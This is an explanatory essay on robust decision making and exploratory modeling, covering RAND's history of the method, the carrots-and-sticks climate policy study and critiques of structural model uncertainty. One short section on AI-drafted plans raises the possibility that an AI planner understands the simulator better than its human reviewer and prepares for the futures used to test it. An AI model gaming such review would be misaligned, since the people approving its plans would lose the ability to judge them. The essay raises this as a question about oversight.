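# Robust decision making and exploratory modeling for testing plans against many possible futures

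## Why test a plan against many futures

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for judging plans whose results depend on things nobody can forecast. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit policy research institute, developed it out of an argument about military simulations in the 1980s. Analysts run a computer model of a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of assumptions, look for the conditions in which the plan does badly, and then change the plan or compare it with others. Water agencies have applied RDM to their long-range supply plans, and RAND used it to advise Congress on terrorism insurance.

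Plans need testing against many futures because people must approve them before anyone knows how they will turn out. A dam or a power station may stand for decades, and whether it was worth building will depend on rainfall, prices, population and the choices of later governments. Forecasts may be of little help with such decisions. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), gives two examples. In the 1970s, analysts projected US energy use in 2000 from a century of data in which energy use had risen in step with national output. Nearly all the projections were much too high, even with an allowance for uncertainty, because the 1973 oil shock led to changes in technology and behaviour that the historical trend did not contain. In the second, shorter-range example, the US Federal Reserve asks professional economists each year for a range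 that they are 90% sure will contain the next year's change in GDP. Between 1993 and 2010 the true figure fell outside the range in 6 of 18 years, where well-judged ranges would have missed about twice.

These two hand-picked cases suggest that a forecaster's stated confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy, which is a problem for anyone whose plan has to work for fifty years. They do not show that forecasting is hopeless, and it clearly isn't in many fields.

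### Deep uncertainty

A *plan* is a set of actions, possibly with rules for changing them later. Policy analysts also call it a "strategy" or "policy". A *future* is one set of values for everything the planner does not control, for example 10% less rain, expensive imported water and slow population growth. The *simulator* is the computer model that calculates the outcome of a plan in a given future, and the *ensemble* is the set of futures in which analysts run the plan.

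Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out RDM at length in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They call a situation *deeply uncertain* when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the main forces at work relate to one another, what probabilities to put on the uncertain quantities, and how to value the possible outcomes. A definition from a 2019 textbook, reproduced in Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty*, adds disagreement about the system's boundaries. The economist Frank Knight had drawn a similar distinction in 1921, between ignorance that people can reliably quantify and ignorance that they cannot. Kalra and colleagues illustrate Knight's distinction with car crashes, whose likelihood anyone can calculate from ample records, and land use several decades from now, for which no one could give a reliable probability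 or check it.

Disagreement about probabilities matters as much as not knowing them. One engineer may have a firm view about future rainfall, but if the farmers and the finance ministry have different views, and no evidence will settle the matter before the decision is due, the group has no shared probability to work with.

### Two orders of work

The usual way to handle uncertainty is to settle the forecast first. World Bank (2022) puts the traditional question as "Which investment option best meets our goals given our beliefs about the future?" and uses the common name for the approach, *predict-then-act*. In its formal version, analysts list the possible futures, agree on a probability for each, and score every plan in every future on a scale of value, or *utility*. They then rank the plans by expected utility, the average score weighted by probability:

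EU(i) = p₁·u(i,1) + p₂·u(i,2) + … + pₙ·u(i,n)

Here pⱼ is the probability of future j, and u(i,j) is the utility of plan i if future j occurs. The best plan is the one with the highest total.

The choice between plans can depend heavily on the probability assigned to each future. Suppose a town can either rely on imported water or build a recycling plant. In this invented example, imports score 100 if the climate stays wet and 20 if it dries out, while recycling scores 70 and 60. If the chance of drying is p, imports have an expected utility of 100 − 80p and recycling has one of 70 − 10p. Reasoning correctly, someone who puts p at 0.2 will choose imports, by 84 to 68, and someone who puts it at 0.6 will choose recycling, by 64 to 52.

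This arithmetic is sound, and Lempert and colleagues agree that when its assumptions hold, formal decision analysis can claim to be the only logically consistent basis for a choice. Their complaint is about cases where nobody has a good basis for p. Experts tend to underestimate how often events will surprise them, so asking more experts does not solve the problem. Where several parties have a stake, each tends to favour the probabilities that support the policy it already wanted. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two typical results. One is gridlock, in which people argue over projections and never get to the solutions. The other is overconfidence, in which they settle on a plan that fails when the future turns out differently from what they expected.

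The alternative, which Kalra and colleagues call *agree-on-decisions*, reverses this order. Analysts start with a plan, often one already under consideration, and run it through the whole ensemble to see where it fails, without first deciding which futures are likely. Lempert and colleagues describe this as an attempt at refutation. Someone claims that the plan does well whatever happens, and the analysts use a computer to search for a plausible future in which it doesn't. The claim grows stronger if a long search finds none, but if it finds some, the parties have a description of the plan's weak spot and can try to repair it. RDM organises this work with a framing table, known as XLRM, and a cycle of steps.

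In the town example, reversing the order shows that imports fail if the climate dries, and that the choice flips when the chance of drying is 3/7, or about 43%. The farmers and the ministry no longer have to agree on an exact number, only on whether the chance is above or below 43%. If they can't, they at least know what they disagree about and can look for a plan that does tolerably either way, such as a smaller plant that the town can enlarge.

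Robust decision making still needs judgements of likelihood, but only at the end and only about the few conditions that turned out to matter, whereas predict-then-act needs them at the start and for everything. With two plans and one uncertain quantity, a careful decision analyst would have calculated the same break-even point. The methods differ more when dozens of uncertain quantities do harm only in combination, because nobody can guess beforehand which break-even points to calculate. The case for leaving likelihoods until the end also seems stronger for groups than for individuals, because people with conflicting beliefs have no shared average to take. A single person with considered beliefs about every future could average over them, however shaky they are, and would need some argument for not doing so.

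### Where the method came from

Expected-utility analysis took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, when computing was scarce and analysts could do little more than calculate a single answer from a single best estimate. By the early 1980s, RAND had enough computing power to simulate military campaigns in some detail, and it worked hard to use these simulations to advise on weapons and strategy. Everyone involved knew the models were imperfect, but they disagreed about whether the models were useful.

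In early April 1982, Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and a few days later a British task force sailed for the South Atlantic. Both sides' forces were well known, and the roughly two months before the fighting left plenty of time for analysis. The sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to provide insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth if it came from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

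Britain won, but lost a ship to an anti-ship missile that proved unexpectedly effective. RAND researchers who later developed RDM came to think that the sceptics had asked the wrong question, and that the useful test was whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them. For that purpose, a run in which the missiles worked better than expected might have been valuable even if nobody could say how probable it was. The modellers never took up the challenge, so nobody learned how well the simulations would have worked as forecasts or as advice, and the episode illustrates the researchers' argument without testing it.

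Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, developed a theory of modelling from the dispute during an Army project on the value of intelligence and electronic warfare. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) includes a fable about the dispute. The Joint Chiefs of Staff commission the ultimate combat simulation. The best experts define it and include every detail, because any detail might prove decisive. The program grows to several million lines, and setting up its hundreds of thousands of inputs takes so long that analysts can run only a few cases. Critics find cases in which a small change swings the outcome, and each repair risks new bugs. The project eventually collapses, and work begins at once on a successor.

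Bankes attributed the failure to a lack of experimental checks, not to size or bad software. Digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions are also very large, and some are written in old programming languages, but they have been enormously successful because experimenters can check their predictions. Nobody can do the same for a combat model of a third world war. Without that test, modellers tend to judge quality by completeness, so they keep adding detail, which cannot replace the missing experiments.

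*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) gave the distinction its lasting names the next year. A *consolidative* model combines the known facts and is used as a substitute for the real system, which is reasonable if people can validate it. An *exploratory* model includes the modeller's guesses where knowledge runs out, and people don't treat it as a substitute for the real system. Each run shows how the world would behave if its guesses were right, and by running many combinations, the analyst learns which assumptions lead to which consequences. The same program can be either kind of model, depending on how people use it and what they claim based on it.

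RDM combined this idea with older ones. Comparing explicit options in explicit states of the world came from decision analysis, and considering several futures without ranking them by likelihood came from scenario planning. The search for assumptions that would make a plan fail if they proved false came from *assumption-based planning*, which RAND had devised to help the Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. The first published studies of this kind appeared in the second half of the 1990s, including *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis*, by Brooks, Bankes and Bennett, for the Air Force. The name "robust decision making" came with the 2003 book, which uses "scenario" for a single run. Later RDM work generally uses the word for a group of futures that share a few conditions, usually futures in which a plan fails. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*,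 still describes the aim of RDM as improving decisions and not predictions.

### What a model that cannot predict is good for

Sceptics asked in 1982 why a model's output should influence anyone's decision if nobody can trust its predictions, and their question still deserves an answer.

Bankes replies, in part, that some conclusions require very little from a model. One plausible run can be enough to overturn a general claim, such as a planner's claim that a policy cannot backfire. If an option still comes out ahead when an analyst stacks the assumptions against it, the exact values hardly matter. And sometimes two options rank the same way in every version of the model that anyone finds plausible, even though the outcomes vary enormously. In each case the analyst uses the model only to show that certain assumptions lead to certain results, and has to supply the rest of the argument. Bankes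 compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through a long argument but gives them no reason to believe it.

The 2007 debate over terrorism insurance is an example. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers dropped terrorism cover for commercial buildings, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which promised insurers federal compensation for losses from very large attacks. When the act came up for renewal, a central question was whether it cost taxpayers money or saved it. Without the act, fewer owners would have insurance, and a future Congress might well decide to bail them out after an attack, but no one knew how much it would pay.

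The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that Congress would pay nothing toward uninsured losses after a terrorist attack, and on that assumption the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act was a net cost to taxpayers. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues recount, RAND's analysts let the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover range from 0 to 100%, and ran their model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs. Whether the act saved money depended mostly on that share and on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of September 11. The act saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both inputs, and was a net cost only if Congress covered almost none of the uninsured losses.

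Legislators only had to judge whether it was plausible that the government would leave uninsured owners with nothing after a catastrophe, and many thought it was not. They didn't have to forecast an attack or the mood of a future Congress. Congress renewed the act. RAND credits the analysis with a significant part in the debate, but RAND developed the method, and its account can't show how the vote would have gone without the analysis. The result also depended on RAND's model of how insurers and their customers behave, and on a commercial firm's estimate of attack risk as the point of comparison.

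Analysts cannot examine every plausible model or every future, so "the plan never failed" means only that it never failed in the runs they made. More computing narrows this gap but does not close it. RAND researchers argue in *Validation of exploratory modeling* that because analysts cannot validate the model, they have to validate the research strategy. That means defending the ensemble of models they chose to explore, the way they sampled from it, and the reasoning that leads from the runs to the conclusion. A mistake in any of these can make a fragile plan look safe.

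RDM is one of several methods known as *decision making under deep uncertainty* (DMDU). *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* maps sequences of actions and the points at which one is no longer good enough and planners need to switch to another. *Info-gap* analysis measures how wrong the best estimate can be before a plan misses its requirements; Kalra and colleagues include an application to earthquake resilience in water systems. *Decision scaling* first finds the climate conditions that would cause a system trouble, then checks how far climate projections point toward those conditions.

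### Plans from AI systems

In all these cases people drew up the plan, and whoever had to approve it could question them about it. AI systems can now draft plans as well, and a reviewer may have to accept or reject one that they could not have written and whose effects nobody can forecast. The reversed order of work looks relevant here because it starts from a finished plan and tests how it fares, which does not require following the reasoning that produced it. Such a test could fit into proposals for dividing the labour, such as Eric Drexler's open agency model, in which some AI systems propose plans, others assess them and people choose.

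Testing a plan against many futures requires a simulator that the reviewer has reason to trust and futures that the planner has not simply prepared for. A water agency can get both from its own engineers. But when an AI writes the plan, it may understand the simulator better than the person relying on it. Could the checks that RAND developed for human plans let that person reject a bad plan and approve a good one without predicting what either would do?

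## One analysis from start to finish

The XLRM table and the cycle of steps are easiest to understand through a real case, and a RAND study of "carrots and sticks" for climate policy, published in 2000, is a good one. Its model was small, and the study includes the equations, the input ranges and the cases that went against its conclusion.

### The XLRM table and the five steps

The table, which Lempert and colleagues used in their 2003 book, has four parts. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which are everything that affects the outcome but is outside the planner's control. L stands for levers, the actions the planner can take, and a plan is some combination of them. R stands for the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to outcomes, which in most RDM work means the simulator. M stands for measures of performance, the outcomes by which people will judge a plan. For a town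 that needs a secure water supply, rainfall goes under X, a recycling plant under L, a computer model of reservoirs and demand under R, and cost and days of shortage under M.

Some items fit more than one category. A carbon price is a lever for a legislature and an uncertainty for a power company, so the parties have to agree on whose decision they are analysing before they argue about results. Deciding who should fill in each category is harder when an AI system has drawn up the plan.

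Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2015), in *A New Decision Science for Complex Systems*, draw the method as a loop, which comes to five steps:

1. The parties frame the decision by filling in the XLRM table.
2. Analysts run each plan through the simulator in many futures and store the results.
3. They search the stored results for the conditions that a plan's failures have in common. Analysts now often use statistical algorithms for this, under the name *scenario discovery*.
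4. The parties weigh the trade-offs, for example how much a plan gives up in mild futures in order to do better in harsh ones.
5. They devise better plans, using what they learned about the failures, and go round again.

A surprise at any step can send people back to the table to add an uncertainty or lever they had left out. The method leaves the final choice to the decision makers. Workman et al. (2021) divide the loop differently, using five stages for climate policy, where they think the usual models handle deep uncertainty and conflicting values badly.

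### Should a carbon tax come with subsidies?

*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) addresses a dispute in climate policy. Governments like to pay people to adopt low-emission technology, through subsidies and tax credits (the carrots). Economic theory generally favours making emitters pay, through a carbon tax or tradable permits (the stick). The argument is that if a well-set tax doesn't persuade someone to switch technology, switching isn't worth the cost, and a subsidy would be wasteful.

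That argument assumes that a buyer's choice has no side effects on other buyers. But early adopters of solar power may help lower its price for everyone, because manufacturers' costs fall with practice. Neighbours can also learn from early adopters how well the technology works. Nobody pays early adopters for either benefit, so too few people go first. Economists call this a *coordination failure*. A subsidy might fix it, but only if the side effects are large, and in the late 1990s nobody knew how large they were.

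Robalino and Lempert's analysis fits into the XLRM table as follows.

| Part | In the carrots and sticks study |
|---|---|
| X, uncertainties | How fast technologies get cheaper with use, how fast users learn from one another, how much users differ and dislike risk, how badly climate change hurts the economy, and others |
| L, levers | A carbon tax and a subsidy for low-emission energy, giving three plans: tax only, subsidy only, and both combined |
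| R, relationships | An agent-based model of how technologies spread, joined to a simple model of economic growth |
| M, measures | The value of world economic output from 1995 to 2045, with later years discounted; carbon emissions |

The model had more than 40 parameters, and the authors varied 15 of them. Unlike the original paper, later summaries of the study count 30 uncertain inputs, add a fourth plan of doing nothing, and describe a fit to history from 1950 to 2000 instead of the use of data for 1995.

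An *agent-based model* simulates many individual decision makers, or agents, and adds up what they do. Here each agent is a producer that needs energy and chooses among three sources, with high emissions (such as coal), medium emissions (such as natural gas) or low emissions (such as renewables or new nuclear plants). An agent picks the source with the highest expected payoff:

payoff = performance^α × cost^(α−1) − λ × (variance of performance + variance of cost)

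The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about performance compared with cost. The number λ is its dislike of risk, so a high λ counts heavily against a technology about which the agent knows little. Both numbers differ from agent to agent. In each period an agent asks a sample of the others how their equipment has performed and updates its estimate. Costs fall with use, according to

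cost = first cost × N^(−β)

where N is the number of units that people have adopted so far. With β at 0.2, every doubling of N cuts the cost by about 13%. Emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide, which takes a share of output, and costly energy slows growth.

Both policies adjust to events. The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5% a year, but falls back to $100 if the world economy shrinks. It also adjusts if it costs more than the damage that further emissions would do. The subsidy covers 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends permanently when that technology has half the market, or if it has not reached 20% after 15 years. Robalino and Lempert chose the settings that worked best in one average future, so a small part of their RDM study uses the predict-then-act approach. They report that early trials were not very sensitive to this shortcut.

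### Finding 1,611 futures

The authors took some ranges for the uncertain inputs from published estimates and made others wide enough to cover their ignorance. Most combinations of values from those ranges would make the model contradict known facts, so each combination had to pass three tests. First, it had to reproduce the 1995 market shares of the three kinds of energy. Second, it had to reproduce that year's carbon emissions and the energy and carbon used per unit of output. Third, it could not let a new technology go from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years, which was already faster than energy technologies had historically spread.

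The search used a *genetic algorithm*, which scores a batch of candidates, recombines and randomly alters the better ones to make the next batch, and repeats this many times. It found 1,611 varied sets of inputs that passed the tests. The tests ruled out, for example, combinations in which agents hardly cared about cost and those that paired very fast learning with very steep cost declines.

When Robalino and Lempert ran the model forward from these 1,611 starting points, emissions during the 21st century ranged from about 1 billion to more than 30 billion tons a year. All of these futures agreed with the 1995 data. They argue that a more detailed model would not necessarily have narrowed the range, because unless history is completely determined, even a perfect model would have to be able to produce many different pasts, and so would also produce a wide range of futures.

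This is a good reason to doubt any single forecast from such a model. It is weaker evidence about how wide the true range is, because the spread depends on the input ranges the authors chose, a check against a single year, and a speed limit. A check against several decades of data could have eliminated more of the 1,611.

### Where the tax alone wins

Fifteen uncertain inputs were too many to explore exhaustively or display on a screen, so Robalino and Lempert first looked for the ones that mattered. They fitted a statistical model to the 1,611 futures to estimate how each input, alone or with another, changed the chance that low-emission technology would have more than 20% of the market in 2045. Four inputs stood out: how fast the low-emission technology gets cheaper, how many others each agent consults, how much agents dislike risk, and how much their preferences differ. They added the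 severity of climate damage as a fifth, then ran the plans on a grid of values for these five inputs while holding the other ten at their averages.

They scored each plan by its *regret*, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available plan. In the town example from the previous section, imports score 20 and recycling scores 60 if the climate dries, so imports have a regret of 40 and recycling has none. In the climate study, regret is a loss of economic output.

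The subsidy alone was never a viable response. The tax alone did best only when climate damage was modest and the world resembled the one in economics textbooks, where agents are alike, costs fall little with use and people learn little from one another. Otherwise the combined plan did best, and it also made economic output less variable.

Varying agents' preferences more widely changed the results even though the average agent stayed the same, so a model with one representative agent would show no effect. When preferences varied more in the simulation, some agents were already keen on the new technology. A subsidy led many of them to buy it, and their purchases made it cheaper and better understood for everyone else. The effect levelled off once a fairly extreme agent's preference was about twice the average.

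Risk aversion had a less simple effect. The combined plan did better when risk aversion was low or high, and the tax did better in between. When agents don't mind risk, the technology spreads anyway and the subsidy speeds it up cheaply. When they are very averse to risk, a few bad early experiences can stall adoption for years, and a subsidy costs more but gets it started again.

To make this useful to policymakers, the authors merged the four technology inputs into one scale running from "classical" (all four small) to strongly non-classical. They then looked for the break-even point, as in the town example, and found it at about a one-in-three chance that the side effects are important, although the figure shifts with the chance of serious climate damage. Anyone who thinks important side effects are more likely than that should want the subsidy as well as the tax.

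Break-even odds also reflect the relative size of the gain and the loss. If the combined plan gains G where the side effects matter and loses L where they don't, it is the better bet when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, where p is the probability that they matter. A break-even p of one third means that G is about twice L, so leaving out the subsidy where it is needed loses about twice as much as adding it where it isn't. This asymmetry is the main reason to call the combined plan robust.

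The one-in-three figure is less certain than it looks. The calculation gives equal weight to five levels of the non-classical scale and moves all four inputs up that scale together, so it leaves out worlds in which, for example, costs fall steeply but people don't share information. The top of the scale also combines very fast learning with very steep cost declines, a pairing that the 1995 tests appear to have ruled out. Giving that end less weight would probably raise the odds a policymaker needs before choosing the subsidy, since the subsidy's gains are likely to be large there.

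### The search for counter-examples

The conclusion so far was based on a grid that held ten of the 15 inputs fixed. Robalino and Lempert therefore ran the genetic algorithm again, this time across the full range of all the inputs, to look for futures in which the tax alone beat the combined plan. Trying to refute one's own conclusion is a usual step in RDM. Lempert, Popper and colleagues recall that the search ran while Robalino and Lempert were writing the paper, and they offer the study as a template for drawing policy conclusions from exploratory models.

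The original paper reports that the search examined roughly 5,000 points and found three kinds of case, outside the region already mapped, in which the tax alone did better. In one kind, agents did not learn at all. In another, they learned only slightly and all had the same preferences. Both are close to the classical world, so they extend the original finding without contradicting it. Later retellings say only that the search found no plausible counter-example.

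The remaining cases in which the tax alone won were those where energy prices had no effect on economic growth. Presumably the tax then reduces emissions at almost no cost, so the subsidy, which the government has to pay for, adds little. This explanation does not depend on learning or variety among agents. The first pass could not have found these cases because it held the effect of energy prices on growth at its average. The screening had given no reason to vary that input, since it had no detectable influence on the market share of low-emission technology, but it still affected the gap between the two plans.

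The exception assumes that energy prices have exactly zero effect on growth. That value is at the very edge of the range the analysts allowed, and few economists would insist on it. The analysts still judged that the combined plan was probably the most robust, which seems fair. But a policymaker who believed that energy prices barely affect growth would have reason to reconsider the subsidy.

Two problems limit what a search like this can show when it finds no counter-examples. First, some futures gave results too erratic to interpret. Where agents could switch technology at low cost, chance events early in a run changed the outcome so much that the authors could not detect any difference between the plans. Second, there are too many combinations of inputs to test them all. Even with just a high and a low value for each of 15 inputs, that would take 32,768 runs, several times the number of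 points the search examined. A genetic algorithm does much better than random sampling because it concentrates on promising areas, but the authors say it cannot guarantee that no counter-examples exist.

### One model

Every future in the study came from the same set of equations, so searching over the inputs could not reveal a mistake in the equations themselves. In an earlier version, Robalino and Lempert tied climate damage to each year's emissions, and the combined plan looked less attractive than it did when they tied damage to the carbon dioxide accumulated in the air. The accumulated amount is the more reasonable choice, but the example shows that rewriting one equation can shift a result that thousands of runs seemed to support.

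The researchers acknowledged other weaknesses. The model's agents consult one another at random, which the researchers called "almost certainly a poor representation" of real networks, and the rate of learning could not be tied to any data. The model also leaves out the effect of policy on invention and on improvements in energy efficiency. The findings on falling costs were better supported. A β of about 0.1, one sixth of the estimate for natural gas turbines, was enough to justify a subsidy if agents differed and disliked risk. Even so, the researchers said they could offer only general recommendations and could not say how large a subsidy should be.

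The carrots and sticks result has some outside support. Goulder and Schneider, using a conventional and quite differently built model of the US economy, had found that a carbon tax should come with a subsidy only when research produces benefits that spill over to other firms. CoMSES, an online catalogue of agent-based models, found no published code for *A new decision sciences for complex systems* (Lempert 2002), which returned to the example, so a sceptic who wanted to test the agreement further would probably have to rebuild the carrots and sticks model from the printed equations.

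The study did little of the fifth step. The combined plan was on the list from the beginning, and the study did not use the failures it found to redesign that plan, for instance by changing when the subsidy ends. The model also left out politics, assuming that governments would follow the tax and subsidy rules for decades. Lempert and several colleagues later built a simulation in which firms and government influence each other and their bargaining sets the carbon price. According to their 2015 slides, they ran nine policy designs in 6,000 futures, 50 times each, for 2.7 million runs. Exempting established firms from the carbon price made little difference. Passing the revenue from high emitters to low emitters could, in some futures, change the economy's annual rate of decarbonization by about one percentage point for decades.

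## When the model's structure is wrong

Robalino and Lempert searched for counter-examples by varying their model's inputs but not its equations. Modellers call doubt about a model's input values *parametric uncertainty* and doubt about the form of its equations, including what they leave out, *structural uncertainty*.

Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) report in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that most energy studies that examine uncertainty vary only the input data. Davis and Popper (2019) argue in *Confronting Model Uncertainty in Policy Analysis for Complex Systems* that analysts already have methods for questioning the model itself, and that policymakers should demand that analysts use them.

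### Two curves through the same ten years

Suppose a town's demand for water grows from 100 units to 163 in ten years. In this invented example, one modeller thinks that growth feeds on itself, so demand rises by 5% a year:

demand in year t = 100 × 1.05^t

Another thinks that the town simply adds about the same number of households each year:

demand in year t = 100 + 6.3 × t

The exponential and the straight line both start at 100 and reach 163 in year ten. Within those ten years they are furthest apart around year five, when the exponential is at about 128 and the straight line at about 131.5, a gap of 3%. If the town's meters are only accurate to within 3%, the record cannot show which modeller is right. But in year 50 the exponential gives 1,147 and the straight line gives 415.

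An analyst who has only the exponential model can still vary its growth rate. Rates from about 4.7% to 5.3% keep year ten within 3% of the recorded figure and give a demand in year 50 of 985 to 1,330. That range is wide, but the straight line's forecast of 415 is far below it. Reaching 415 would take a growth rate of 2.9%, which would put year ten at 133, too low to match the metered figure. A million more runs with rates between 4.7% and 5.3% would not widen the range. Varying the slope of the straight line in the same way gives 391 to 439 in year 50.

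Two plans for the town's capacity in year 50 then fare as follows.

| | Exponential model, all runs | Straight-line model, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Build for 1,400 | Enough water, at most 30% of capacity idle | More than two thirds of capacity idle |
| Build for 450 | Short by more than half | Enough water, at most about 13% idle |

A reviewer who saw only the exponential model would confidently approve the larger plan. By year 20 the curves reach 265 and 226, and the town could distinguish them from meter readings. That gives it a reason to wait if it can build in stages, but waiting isn't an option if it has to commit to a dam in year ten.

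### Several models side by side

The obvious response is to test each plan in both models. For climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) extends this to 100 *integrated assessment models*, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. Rennels and colleagues divided such models into four modules: population, growth and emissions; the climate; the cost of cutting emissions; and the economic damage from warming. They built the 100 models by combining published versions of each module.

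For each model, they calculated the best path of emissions cuts, averaging over the uncertain parameters inside that model. They then scored all 100 paths in all 100 models and picked the path whose largest regret was smallest. That path reaches full decarbonization in 2050. Its peak warming averaged 2.2°C across the models and never exceeded 2.6°C, while some other pairings of path and model reached 5°C.

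Emitting about 500 billion tons too much carbon caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting that much too little. Most of the pattern came from the economic and demographic projections and from the damage module. Regret was highest in models where warming permanently slows economic growth and much lower in models where it only reduces output in the year it occurs. An analyst who varied the parameters of a single damage equation of the second kind would have missed this.

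Another approach is to treat all the models as equally likely and choose the plan with the best average result. When Rennels and colleagues did this, full decarbonization came nearly thirty years later than under robust criteria, and they conclude that averaging may lead to more warming. But the path with the lowest *average* regret also decarbonized by 2050. If regret and welfare are in the same units, minimising average regret is equivalent to maximising average welfare, because the best score available in each model does not depend on the plan being tested. In that case, aversion to regret can't fully explain the delay. Part of it may come from the choice of candidates, because the regret rankings covered only the 100 paths tailored to single models, while the researchers optimised the averaged path separately.

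The 100 models are also less varied than their number suggests. They share five damage equations, five sets of projections and two climate models, so a mistake common to all the damage equations would affect all 100. Few published cost modules fit the framework, so the study was less likely to find futures where fast emissions cuts turn out to be very expensive. None of the models includes climate tipping points, and none of the plans adapts as people learn more.

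The models in any collection can share a structural error, because modellers borrow one another's equations, fit them to the same data and learn from the same teachers. Elder and colleagues know of almost no general way to test structure except comparing whole models, and their review notes that such a comparison can't reveal a bias common to the field. They would like to see blind comparisons, in which teams receive only the same question, though they expect shared habits and scarce data to lead the teams to similar models. Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar criticism of climate economics, where the usual estimates of model uncertainty are at best optimistic lower bounds.

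### Switches and correction terms

Modellers can also put rival mechanisms inside one model and switch between them. The town's modellers could settle on a growth law with one extra number, θ:

growth per year = r × demand^θ

This is the exponential when θ is 1 and the straight line when θ is 0. With θ at 0.5, and r set so that demand still reaches 163 in year ten, it gives about 570 in year 50. Analysts can now represent the disagreement about structure by varying θ like any other parameter. *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, a paper on simulating complex systems, recommends exploring alternative theories, functions and models together in this way, without waiting for experts to agree.

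The switch covers only the alternative models that someone thought to include. For example, the town might run out of land, and demand might level off at 300. A logistic (S-shaped) curve with that ceiling also starts at 100 and reaches 163 in year ten, and it stays within 3% of the exponential over those ten years. In year 50 it gives about 292, and no value of θ between 0 and 1 gives a result close to that.

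Statisticians have another device, the *discrepancy term*, which treats the model as wrong by some amount and tries to estimate the amount:

reality = model output + discrepancy + measurement error

*The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) explains that this matters to a decision maker because a good outcome in the model does not ensure a good one in the world. The discrepancy is hard to estimate for conditions nobody has seen. If the exponential is right, the straight-line model has missed by at most 3% in the first ten years, and a 3% correction to its figure of 415 would still leave it far below the exponential's 1,147. The modeller could let the discrepancy grow over time, but would have to guess how fast, which raises the same disagreement as choosing between the two models.

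Energy planners also use *modelling to generate alternatives*, which *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) describes as a way to address structural uncertainty. The analyst finds the cheapest plan, then searches for very different plans that cost almost as much. If the model has left something out, such as local opposition to power lines, one of these may be the better choice. The method is useful against small omissions, but the equations stay the same throughout, so the search excludes any plan that looks very bad because an equation is wrong.

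### The model-land critique

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, object to much of this effort. Model-land is their name for a hypothetical world in which people test simulations against other simulations and know all of a model's flaws exactly. Working there is comfortable because the statistics are valid and there is always something to improve. Problems arise when someone optimises a plan there and expects it to be the best plan in reality, or treats the share of runs with some outcome as the probability of that outcome. Thompson and Smith argue that presenting results this way amounts to an unstated expert judgement that the model's structure is perfect.

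Thompson and Smith support this with the *Hawkmoth Effect*. Under the Butterfly Effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions of a chaotic system grows until the forecast is useless. Forecasters can handle that by running the model from many slightly different starting points, provided that the equations are right. If the equations are slightly wrong, even a perfect set of starting points leads to forecasts that become increasingly misleading. People know how to put probabilities on a starting point because it is a set of numbers, but a model is a function, and Thompson and Smith see no clear way to put a relevant probability distribution on all possible functions. They also don't see why the spread of several imperfect models should represent the probabilities of real outcomes. The mathematics concerns complex dynamical systems, but the town's two curves show that a wrong structure can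 do great damage even without chaos.

Their other concern is the *Big Surprise*, an event that the model cannot produce. Before 2007, central banks and many academics relied on economic models with no financial sector. The modellers knew about this omission, and Thompson and Smith think it may well have prevented the models from producing a banking collapse, whatever the inputs. They also think that adding the missing piece after each crisis does not make the next forecast trustworthy.

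Thompson and Smith still want to use models, and they describe two ways out of model-land. When a model makes frequent forecasts that people can soon check, as in weather forecasting, its record shows how far to trust it. When the forecast is a one-off or the outcome is decades away, experts have to judge how the model relates to reality and state that judgement. Thompson and Smith give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. Its experts gave only about a two-thirds chance that warming in 2100 would fall inside the range that contained 90% of the model results. That left about a one-in-three chance of warming outside the range, compared with the one in ten implied by the models alone.

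Exploratory modellers can accept much of this. In *Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty*, Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues (2020) treat a model as an aid to thinking rather than a predictor, as Bankes does, though they don't present this as an answer to Thompson and Smith. An analyst who follows them never treats the number of runs that produce an outcome as a measure of its probability. Jan Kwakkel had already argued in *Managing deep uncertainty* (2017) that people can never completely understand complex systems, and that exploratory modelling should therefore be combined with adaptive plans and a joint effort by the parties to make sense of the problem.

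This answers the objection about probabilities but only partly answers the one about surprises. RDM analysts report that a plan held up across thousands of futures, and people who hear this will take it as a claim about the world. That claim depends on whether the model's structure is good enough, which the runs cannot show. A failure found in the runs is easier to assess, because people can ask whether the chain of events that caused it could really happen.

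Elder and colleagues want energy modellers to stop presenting projections as findings and to look for explanations that people can test without the model. They say modellers should try to show that a result comes from a bug, their choice of data or the way they represented the system, and that another explanation fits equally well. In one of their examples, a study found that nuclear plants with heat storage displaced wind farms, batteries and gas plants. The researchers traced this to a mechanism that an engineer could check without seeing the model: the plants store heat and generate more power when demand is high, which leaves the middle of the day to cheap solar panels and reduces the need for batteries.

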